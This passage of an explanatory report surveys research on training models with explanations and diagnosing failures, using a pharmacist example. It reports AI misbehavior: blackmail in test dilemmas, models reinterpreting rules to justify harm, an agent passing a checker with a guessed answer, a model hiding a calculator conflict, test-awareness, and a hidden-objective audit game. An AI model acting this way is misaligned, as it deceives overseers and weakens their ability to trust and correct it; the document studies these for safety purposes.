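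Including reasons may not account for the whole drop. The first dataset contained responses that Claude already gave without help, and a model may learn little from its own ordinary behavior. The extra instructions could also have improved the responses in other ways. A cleaner test would improve both datasets equally and include reasons in only one.

The advice dataset depended heavily on careful rewriting. Claude produced it from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave:

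1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent a dilemma that involves one of them.
3. Draft the user's question.
4. Review and improve the question.
5. Draft an answer, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Rewrite the answer with the relevant section in view.

Without step 4, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Advice on ethical dilemmas was therefore nearly useless until Claude rewrote it to fit the principles.

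Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, which they describe as a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Both datasets included reasons, so this figure measures the benefit of using advice instead of near-copies, not the benefit of adding reasons.

The researchers also don't report how many hours people spent writing the constitution and trying many versions of the data. Models wrote the dilemmas, answers and reasons. The pharmacist could divide the work in a similar way, by writing a page of principles for a model to turn into examples. If that page took her eight hours, it would have to improve the assistant more than 240 ratings would to be the better use of her time.

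### Why training close to the test misled

The near-copies lowered the test score but did not improve results on held-out audits, which are automated tests that cover a wider range of misconduct. In each near-copy, an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it. A model can learn to recognize that setup and behave well in it without becoming more honest elsewhere. The score then falls while most of the underlying problem remains, so it is no longer a useful warning.

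Anthropic had this problem with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on the near-copies, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. Among the experimental models, the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

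The pharmacist would run the same risk if she trained the assistant on fifty versions of the metformin question. The assistant might get all fifty right and still recommend the usual dose of digoxin. She could explain the principle using metformin and keep all her digoxin and gentamicin questions for testing.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution through documents about it, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts. Training on a large set of these documents, along with stories that describe an AI character's reasons and inner life, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats, and the improvement in behavior lasted through reinforcement learning.

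### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on models from other companies. A model spec is a written description of how a model should behave. Midtraining adds a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

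In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had already trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the conversations were identical, this difference came from the reasons given in the earlier documents.

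They then tried the method on dilemmas like the blackmail scenario. These are the rates of misbehavior:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to reach comparable results. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents.

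Li, Wichers and colleagues also took five rules and either explained each one or split it into many smaller rules, keeping the total length the same for both versions. Both versions reduced misbehavior, but explanations did more to prevent a model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the smaller rules and 2% with explanations. These results suggest that if the pharmacist has written five rules and has an hour left, she should explain them before adding more.

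Other developers have had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Example conversations improved behavior on all four of the team's safety tests, and midtraining helped on most of them. But midtraining helped only after the team had spent many weeks of full-time work on it, which a token count doesn't include.

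OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports no meaningful improvement on realistic agent tasks after training on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose well and why. Documents about AIs that choose badly led to similar results. OpenAI deliberately left out later safety training, so its experiment doesn't test whether documents and examples work well together, as they did for Li, Wichers and colleagues.

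Like explanations, reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. Behavior improved across dozens of tests, including some in areas outside the training.

### How examples can override an explanation

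Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions in which midtraining fails. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, and trained a model with 110 billion parameters on documents about a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

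The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, so that the correct answer was the cheapest crew and broke the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to write down a principle and rely on old training data for the rest. The hospital's existing examples may include replies that ignored the eGFR but that a hurried colleague approved anyway. A few dozen of those could cancel the effect of the pharmacist's explanation. It would be worth having an AI model search the examples for conflicts with her principle, then having the pharmacist briefly check the results.

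The model also did poorly on rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised its success rate on two such rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. The pharmacist should therefore add at least one worked example to each principle.

### Wrong and invented reasons

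The cheese experiment also shows how a wrong reason could affect other answers. Suppose the pharmacist writes that the metformin reply was wrong because "the dose was too high". That is true for this patient, but the assistant might learn to recommend lower doses to everyone, including people with healthy kidneys. A mistaken principle could affect thousands of examples instead of the one affected by a mistaken rating.

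People are not always good at identifying why they reached a verdict. In the movie study, annotators who disagreed about whether a review was positive or negative sometimes highlighted some of the same words as evidence. This happened with four phrases, including one that praised a film despite its "numerous flaws". The classifier also did worse when trained only on the highlighted phrases than when trained only on the rest of the text, so the stated reasons left out much of the useful evidence.

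A rule can be inaccurate even when the reason behind it is sensible. One of Hancock and colleagues' annotators explained that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first name. The program interpreted this explanation correctly, but the resulting rule was accurate only 13.6% of the time. Changing the rule to look before the second name raised its accuracy to 66.2%. When the researchers looked for small changes like this to correctly interpreted rules, they found a more accurate version 57% of the time.

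An expert may also recognize a bad answer by instinct and think of a reason afterwards. The pharmacist can test her reason by changing only the detail it depends on. If she believes the metformin reply was wrong because of the patient's eGFR, she can change the eGFR from 25 to 90 and judge the same reply again. If she still judges it wrong, her explanation is incomplete.

She can also apply her rule to replies she has already rated, which takes little extra time. The rule "Fail any usual dose when the eGFR is low" would wrongly fail a good reply about atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug whose dose doesn't depend on kidney function. The disagreement with her earlier rating would show her that she needs to limit the rule to drugs the kidneys clear.

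Correct explanations can still teach the wrong habit if the examples are too alike. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model asked one even when the user asked what 1 + 1 is. A set of examples about kidney function should include plenty of patients and drugs for which the usual dose is right.

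Asking the assistant whether it has learned the principle is an unreliable check. In the trading experiment, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. Google DeepMind found that early versions of Gemini could list their intended traits before they reliably showed them.

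## How to diagnose the cause of a failure

An explanation tells developers why a reply is wrong, but not why the assistant gave it. The metformin mistake could come from the prompt, from old training examples or from a reward model that gives confident replies high scores, and each would need a different repair. Engineers can do most of the work of finding out which it is, but the pharmacist has to make some decisions along the way:

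| Step | What the team does | What the pharmacist decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the failure so that people can count it | Writes a definition that two readers would apply in the same way | Which replies count as the mistake |
| 2. Measure where it concentrates | Counts it by drug, type of question, prompt and model version | Which groups are medically worth comparing |
| 3. List rival causes | Writes down everything that could produce this pattern | Whether the list lacks an obvious suspect |
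| 4. Find a contrast that separates them | Works out what each cause predicts, then tries it | Whether each reply is right |
| 5. Change one thing | Removes the likeliest cause and leaves the rest alone | Whether the new replies are acceptable |
| 6. Check on fresh cases | Tries drugs and patients that played no part in the search | Whether the result is good enough to use |

The definition of the failure should be specific enough that two people can apply it to the same twenty replies and compare their counts. For example, "the reply gives the usual dose although the patient's eGFR is below the limit on the drug's label" is better than "the assistant ignores kidney function", which is too vague to count. If the two people often disagree, the definition needs more work.

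When the team checks whether mistakes are concentrated in one kind of question, it should compare error rates rather than totals. If 60% of the mistakes concern metformin, that suggests a particular problem with metformin when only 5% of the questions concern it, but not when 60% do.

A list of rival causes is useful only if the causes predict different things. Suppose the team has four suspects. It takes ten questions that the assistant usually gets wrong and tries three variations on each. This is what each cause predicts if it is the only one:

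| Suspected cause | Delete the line asking for short answers | Write "severe kidney disease" instead of the eGFR | Use the version saved just before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The assistant can't interpret the number | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The reward model | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The training examples | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

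The pharmacist can judge the thirty replies in an hour. A correct reply in any column points to one suspected cause. Three wrong replies are harder to interpret, because they could result from the training examples, from a cause missing from the list, or from two causes that are each enough to produce the mistake. The training examples therefore need a separate test, such as training a copy of the model without the examples that ignore kidney function.

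The team should make one repair at a time. If it deletes the line, adds an instruction about kidneys and updates the model all at once, the mistake may disappear without anyone learning why. Somebody who later tidies up the prompt could then bring the mistake back.

The team can stop searching when the mistake is rare enough on fresh cases and the fix hasn't caused new mistakes. It should also stop when the chance of success falls below the break-even threshold.

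Deciding how far back to trace a cause is harder, since every cause has its own causes. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, started from the failing test and repeatedly asked which earlier decision had led to the error. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error, or when the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. Developers can sensibly stop at the earliest cause they can change, such as a line in the prompt that produces the mistake.

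### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a diagnosis that followed most of these steps. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

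This did not look alarming at the time. The words became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they occurred. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses did.

That pattern made an internet trend a less likely cause, because a trend should have affected all responses more evenly. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But mentions of goblins seemed to become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

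OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing answers across different tasks could have been misleading, because goblins might appear mainly in tasks where every answer scores well, such as writing fantasy stories.

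A reward with no preference would favor the creature words in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score differences, so it is hard to judge how strong the preference was.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The habit had probably spread from one setting to the other. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, which can make this worse:

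1. The reward raises the scores of playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model writes more answers with goblins in them.
3. Developers use some of those answers as training examples.
4. The model learns the habit from the examples as well, even where the reward never applied.

The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most of the frogs were legitimate. Counting the frogs could not have shown this, because somebody had to decide whether each one belonged in its answer.

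The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the problem is strong but indirect. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the reward and once without it, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. OpenAI also does not explain why the reward gave creature words higher scores, though it could remove the reward without knowing why.

The fixes acted on different parts of the problem:

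| Fix | What it acted on |
|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The setting that produced most of the goblins |
| Removing the reward that favored creature words | The suspected cause |
| Filtering creature words out of the training data | The spread to other settings |
| Adding an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex | The symptom |

On the figures above, retiring the Nerdy personality would cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the model itself didn't change. A drop in the total could therefore make the problem look nearly solved while the model still had it. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

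GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added the instruction to suppress them. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first count. No developer can investigate every odd habit of a model, but breaking down a count by setting takes little human time. It would be worth doing the first time a count nearly triples, even when the habit looks harmless.

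### The smallest change that would have worked

An overseer can also help with diagnosis by showing what should have happened. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, developed this idea for robots. In their example, a robot that has only seen ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner sends it to fetch a glass one. The owner can't tell whether the problem is the glass, the coffee table or the position of the mug. The method works like this:

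1. The user demonstrates the task once, in the scene where the robot failed.
2. A program edits features of the scene, such as an object's color or shape, and runs the robot in each version. It looks for the smallest change that makes the robot's actions match the demonstration.
3. The user sees the failure next to the success in the edited scene, and decides whether the changed feature should matter.
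4. If it shouldn't, the program makes a copy of the demonstration for every value of that feature, and the robot trains on the copies.

Only the user can make the decision in the third step. The program may show that the robot would have fetched a ceramic mug, but it can't determine whether this user thinks of a glass one as a mug or a cup.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings: moving to a colored goal, getting through a locked door and placing objects with a robot arm. Twenty people gave 240 answers about what had caused failures. In all three settings, people who saw the edited successes identified the cause significantly more accurately than people who saw only the failure. The benefit was largest with the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colors. In a pilot study with that arm, five people tried to pick out the relevant features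 without help, and none did better than chance.

People were less reliable at deciding what should matter. When the feature did matter to the task, they recognized this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the robot would have learned to ignore a feature it needed.

The method reduces the number of demonstrations people need to give by copying each one with irrelevant features changed. If color is irrelevant, one demonstration with the robot arm can become 81. Robots performed better on new tasks when the copies were based on more accurate answers from people. But the researchers supplied the demonstrations in the user study themselves, so the results do not show how much of a user's time the method saves. The method also needs a list of features that might matter and a program that can edit them, and it tried every possibility on the list.

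Editing is easier with text. The pharmacist could write the correct metformin reply once, and a program could try hundreds of small changes to the question and the prompt, such as replacing the number with "severe kidney disease", to find those that make the assistant give the same advice. She would look only at the smallest changes that worked and say which shouldn't have made a difference.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

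Much of the recent research on diagnosis concerns agents, which carry out a task in many steps and often work in teams. Suppose the hospital's assistant can look up kidney results. It retrieves last year's eGFR at step 3, calculates a dose at step 9 and gives the wrong advice at step 12. The pharmacist sees only the advice, but correcting it would leave the lookup broken. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) therefore separates the origin of a failure from the point where it takes effect, the first visible sign, the later symptoms and the final result.

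*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people take to find the origin of a failure. Three experts examined 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. For each run, they named the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made it. Together they spent 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their first verdicts.

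Language models from 2024 and early 2025 did the same job badly. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that five existing methods found the right step in 30–36% of the same runs when they used a 2026 model.

Totals across many failures were more reliable than diagnoses of single failures. For one team of agents, all three automatic methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An AI model that often misidentifies the step that caused a failure may therefore still help measure where failures concentrate.

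Longer runs take people more time to diagnose. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had experts judge every step of 289 runs. Each expert spent 14 minutes per run on runs averaging 8 steps, and 31 minutes per run on those averaging 33. Three experts judged each run, for a total of 346 hours.

The 1,140 failed runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected are much longer, averaging 156 steps. At nearly a minute per step, judging every step of a single run would take about two and a half hours. The decisive mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. The researchers' best automatic method found the exact step where it occurred 24.1% of the time, and about 30% of the time with stronger models on a smaller set of 200 runs.

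People also struggle to say where these long runs went wrong. Two annotators working independently chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. A model's low score therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the task.

High scores need just as much care. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to pick out the faulty step from its wording. It did extremely well on errors that researchers had planted, and much worse on failures that arose naturally:

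| Failed runs | Average length | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (Duan and colleagues) | 6 steps | 90.9% |
| Natural failures (Duan and colleagues) | 27 steps | 27.1% |
| Long natural failures (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | 156 steps | 24.1% |

Length and training data also differ between these tests. The program learned from thousands of planted errors but only about two hundred natural failures. Even so, a developer choosing a diagnosis tool should check whether its makers tested it on planted or natural errors.

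Clear rules probably help people agree. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, so a wrong guess it is still testing doesn't count. For *CUADebug* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, annotators recorded the faulty step, the evidence for it, what the agent should have done and how confident they were. They agreed on the step 85.8% of the time before discussing their answers. The pharmacist could record the same four things for each failure she examines, and an engineer could later test her correction.

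*Failure as a Process* (2026) also reports good agreement, with scores between 0.78 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. An AI model drafted every diagnosis, and two people then checked it against the complete run. Some of their agreement may come from starting with the same draft.

Better presentation can save expert time. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, timed ten software developers as they diagnosed failures of a coding agent. The last column combines speed and accuracy:

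| What the developers had | Minutes per failure | Correct | Correct diagnoses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 8.4 | 42% | 3 |
| The log and a chatbot's explanation | 5.2 | 68% | 8 |
| A report with a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes | 3.0 | 89% | 18 |

This is one of the few studies to measure both the time and the accuracy of people's diagnoses, but it is weak evidence. Each developer saw only one failure in each form, and the programming tasks were simple. More than half of the failures in the collection were of a single type, in which the agent ran out of attempts.

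Saving more of the log also helps and takes no expert time. *TelemetrySuffBench* cites earlier work in which complete records, including both what each agent received and what it wrote, improved the search for the faulty step by up to 76.5%.

None of this completes a diagnosis. If the team finds that the assistant used an old kidney result at step 3, they know where one run went wrong. They still have to find out whether the prompt, the training or the lookup tool keeps causing this error.

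### Plausible stories and lucky repairs

A person who reads a log and names a cause has only a hypothesis. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such hypotheses by changing the failed run. A language model read each run, named a faulty step and rewrote the plan or instruction at that point. The agents then continued from that point three times. The hypothesis counted as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two runs but got hardly any further.

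| Tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| General questions, mixed difficulty | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| General questions, easiest level | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the model blamed an agent for not opening a file that the agent had already opened. The explanation sounded reasonable, and only the test showed it was wrong.

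In most of the inconclusive cases, the problem was instead that the agents didn't carry out the change. One agent, told to jump to the bottom of a web page, couldn't do so and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers gave it a scrolling tool and improved its handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been inconclusive. A team should therefore check that a change took effect before ruling out a suspected cause.

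These figures give a rough idea of p, the chance of finding the cause, which is used in the break-even rule. For the general questions of mixed difficulty, Ma and colleagues tested about four hypotheses per failed run and confirmed 16% of them. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%, the same as the invented figure in the pharmacy example. The real chance is probably lower, since all four are likely to fail on a hard case. Ma and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4o, and repaired single runs, whereas the pharmacist wants a fix for a whole class of mistakes.

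A repaired run can be luck. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, took 54 runs that had succeeded and repeated each one three times without changing anything. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one repeat failed. They then compared several ways of repairing 536 failed runs:

| What they did | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole task again | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
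| Ran it again with comments from an AI critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Restarted from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restarted from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restarted from a step with visible symptoms, with an instruction to match | 1 | 20.1% |

The comparison with a random step is the most useful. It suggests that about 4 of the 20 percentage points would have come from restarting anywhere, and that the other 16 came from choosing the step and writing a suitable instruction. Luan and colleagues tested those two together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

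The pharmacist needs the same kind of control. If the assistant gets a question wrong in seven attempts out of ten, it would still get it right 30% of the time after a change that does nothing, so one correct reply is weak evidence that the change worked. Three correct replies in a row would happen by luck only 2.7% of the time.

Even a real improvement can leave the cause uncertain, as it did in the diagnosis of Claude's blackmail.

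### Several causes, hidden symptoms and late discoveries

Experts often disagree about the cause of a failure because it has more than one. In the study by In and colleagues, of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 56.1% were blamed by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. In one example, an expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with starting from code. Carelessness could explain some of this disagreement, but Ma and colleagues found that different changes could each repair the same failed run, which suggests that some failures have more than one cause.

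In the pharmacy, a fix that works for one group of cases but not another would be a sign of several causes. If deleting the line in the prompt corrects the metformin replies but not the digoxin ones, the team should keep the fix, recount the remaining mistakes and see where they concentrate. When several possible causes remain, it makes sense to start with the ones that every expert named.

Hidden symptoms are more dangerous because the failure count falls even though the cause remains. In one task studied by Luan and colleagues, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records. On a rerun they answered 30%, which the automatic checker accepted, but they admitted relying on general historical patterns. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the failure was fixed.

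A hospital could do the same by blocking every reply about metformin for patients with a low eGFR. The count would drop to zero, but the assistant would keep recommending the usual dose of digoxin for those patients. Trying related cases that the block doesn't cover would expose this, as would removing the block on a test copy to see whether the mistake returns. Blocking the replies may still be right at first, since patients can't wait for a diagnosis of the failure, but the team should record the block as temporary and keep looking for the cause.

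If developers find the cause too late, the failure can appear in a version that never had the original fault, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5. The best protection is to run the count on every new version, and on the training examples before training begins. If the hospital's developers reuse the assistant's replies as training examples, the metformin mistake could enter the next version while the pharmacist is still searching for its cause. They can hold back every reply about a drug that the kidneys clear until she has finished, which takes none of her time.

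## Auditing a model's internals

So far the pharmacist's team has changed questions, prompts and training data, and then read the model's replies. This works when the true cause is among those the team thought to test. If the tests rule out every suspected cause, or if the team has none to test, the pharmacist and an engineer can examine the model's activations. These are long lists of numbers, one list for each token at each of the model's many layers. Nobody can read the lists directly, so an auditor needs a tool to translate them.

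### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of recurring patterns, called features:

activation ≈ a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + a₃ × feature 3 + …

The features come from a long fixed list, and nearly all of the strengths (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero at any one token. Training rewards the network for an accurate sum that uses few features.

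The features come without names. To interpret one, the auditor looks at the passages of text on which it is most active and decides what they have in common. At the number 25 in the metformin question, she might see something like this (the readout is invented):

| Feature | Strength | Passages where it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| 48,210 | 5.1 | Case reports of patients with kidney failure |
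| 9,377 | 3.4 | Laboratory results with units |
| 730,554 | 0.9 | People's ages in news stories |

A strong kidney feature here would suggest that the assistant can interpret the number, so the team could investigate another possible cause. The engineer can produce the table, but the pharmacist is better able to judge whether the passages behind feature 48,210 share a medical meaning.

### Turning activations into text and back

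Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that produces ordinary text. Text is not limited to a fixed list of features, which can have unpredictable gaps. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

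loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The double bars with the square mean that the differences between matching numbers in h and R(z) are squared and added up. If h were (0.6, 0.8) and R(z) were (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

The researchers report quality as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the loss from always guessing the average activation. If that guess gave a loss of 0.40, a loss of 0.08 would mean 80%. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which brought them to about 30–40%. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

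In this later stage, reinforcement learning makes a description more likely when the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, and nobody grades the description itself. The two copies could therefore develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

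Reading the output takes a lot of time. The tool produces about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so a 100-token question would produce 50,000 tokens, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute. Somebody has to choose a few tokens to look at or have an AI model summarize the output. Training the tool also takes a lot of compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

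### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for a conversation that ended in Russian and found repeated references to the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. These references began before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the question, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

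They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other languages hardly appeared. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess each user's "real" language. This could happen if someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

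By reading activations, the team found a possible cause, which the training data supported. The researchers don't report a training run without the faulty examples, which would have tested the cause directly. An engineer who already suspected such examples could have found them without activations, by searching for questions paired with answers in a different language, but the descriptions were useful because they suggested what to look for. The researchers don't report how many hours this took, so nobody can compare it with an ordinary search for the cause.

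The researchers used the same tool on a failure closer to the pharmacist's problem. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator for a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the calculator and had then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces the features that contribute to an answer, supported this account.

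References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. The hospital's assistant could fail in a similar way by settling on a dose before it looks up the eGFR, in which case repairing the lookup tool wouldn't change the dose.

### False details in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain details that are not in the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a short poem about a carrot. The description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text.

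Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean royal history, for example, a description could get the dynasty right but name a source that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

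The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and rebuilt the activation from what was left. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

The pharmacist could therefore ignore "a 72-year-old man" if no age appears in the question, and take "poor kidney function" more seriously if it appears at ten tokens in a row. These checks work only for claims about the input. If the description is that the assistant is leaving out the kidney warning to keep its answer short, she can't check this against the question. She would have to test it by deleting the line that asks for short answers.

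Despite these errors, the descriptions can reveal signs that a model recognizes a test, which a rating of its reply won't show. Such a model may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic reports these signs in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

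Nobody can observe what the model registered, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. When they made the questions in 11 tests more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every test. The percentages are rough because they depend on sampling 50 tokens from each conversation. On the blackmail test, the method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's written reasoning. The pharmacist's test questions should therefore look like those that arrive from the wards.

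### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit as a game. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents which said that reward models wrongly favor 52 habits, such as putting chocolate in every kind of recipe. Further training rewarded 47 of the habits. The model also picked up the other five, so it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it had read that reward models favor. It usually did not reveal this objective when asked.

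Four teams who knew none of this then looked for the cause of the model's odd behavior. The hours run until a team discovered that the model had learned about these supposed errors in reward models:

| Team | What it could use | How it found the answer | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals, training data | A feature from a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
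| 2 | Model's internals, training data | Odd replies, then features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, model's internals except sparse autoencoders | Odd replies, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | It did not find the answer | More than 14 | More than 70 |

The third team could have examined activations by other methods but used only the model's outputs and the training data. It collected hundreds of replies and noticed mentions of reward models and of an invented Oxford study. Before it could search the data for those terms, it found one of the documents by searching for a fictional person's name. The game therefore does not show that examining the model's internals was decisive.

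Access to training data probably mattered more than access to the internals, because all three successful teams solved the game by finding the fictional documents. But the fourth team lacked both the data and the internals, so the game can't separate the effects of the two. Its members also came from outside Anthropic and may have differed from the others in experience.

The 1.5-hour time is largely a result of how the organizers formed the teams. They had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders. One member, working in New York, found the documents after 90 minutes, before most of the California members were awake. The organizers then split the team into those who had seen the solution and those who had not. The first team's time is therefore that of its fastest member, and the second team worked without that person.

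Luck also played a part in the search itself. The winning prompt was only the second of its kind that the researcher tried, but they looked at the features active on its final period and went through almost 200 before reaching the right one. Looking at a different word in the same sentence would have led to it much sooner.

Differences in team size make the hours harder to compare. On average, the second team had almost three people working at once and the third fewer than two. People who search in parallel can repeat each other's work, which adds hours but no progress. The two teams with autoencoders averaged about 16 researcher-hours, more than the 10 of the team without them, but there were too few teams to tell which approach is faster. The hours also exclude training the autoencoders beforehand.

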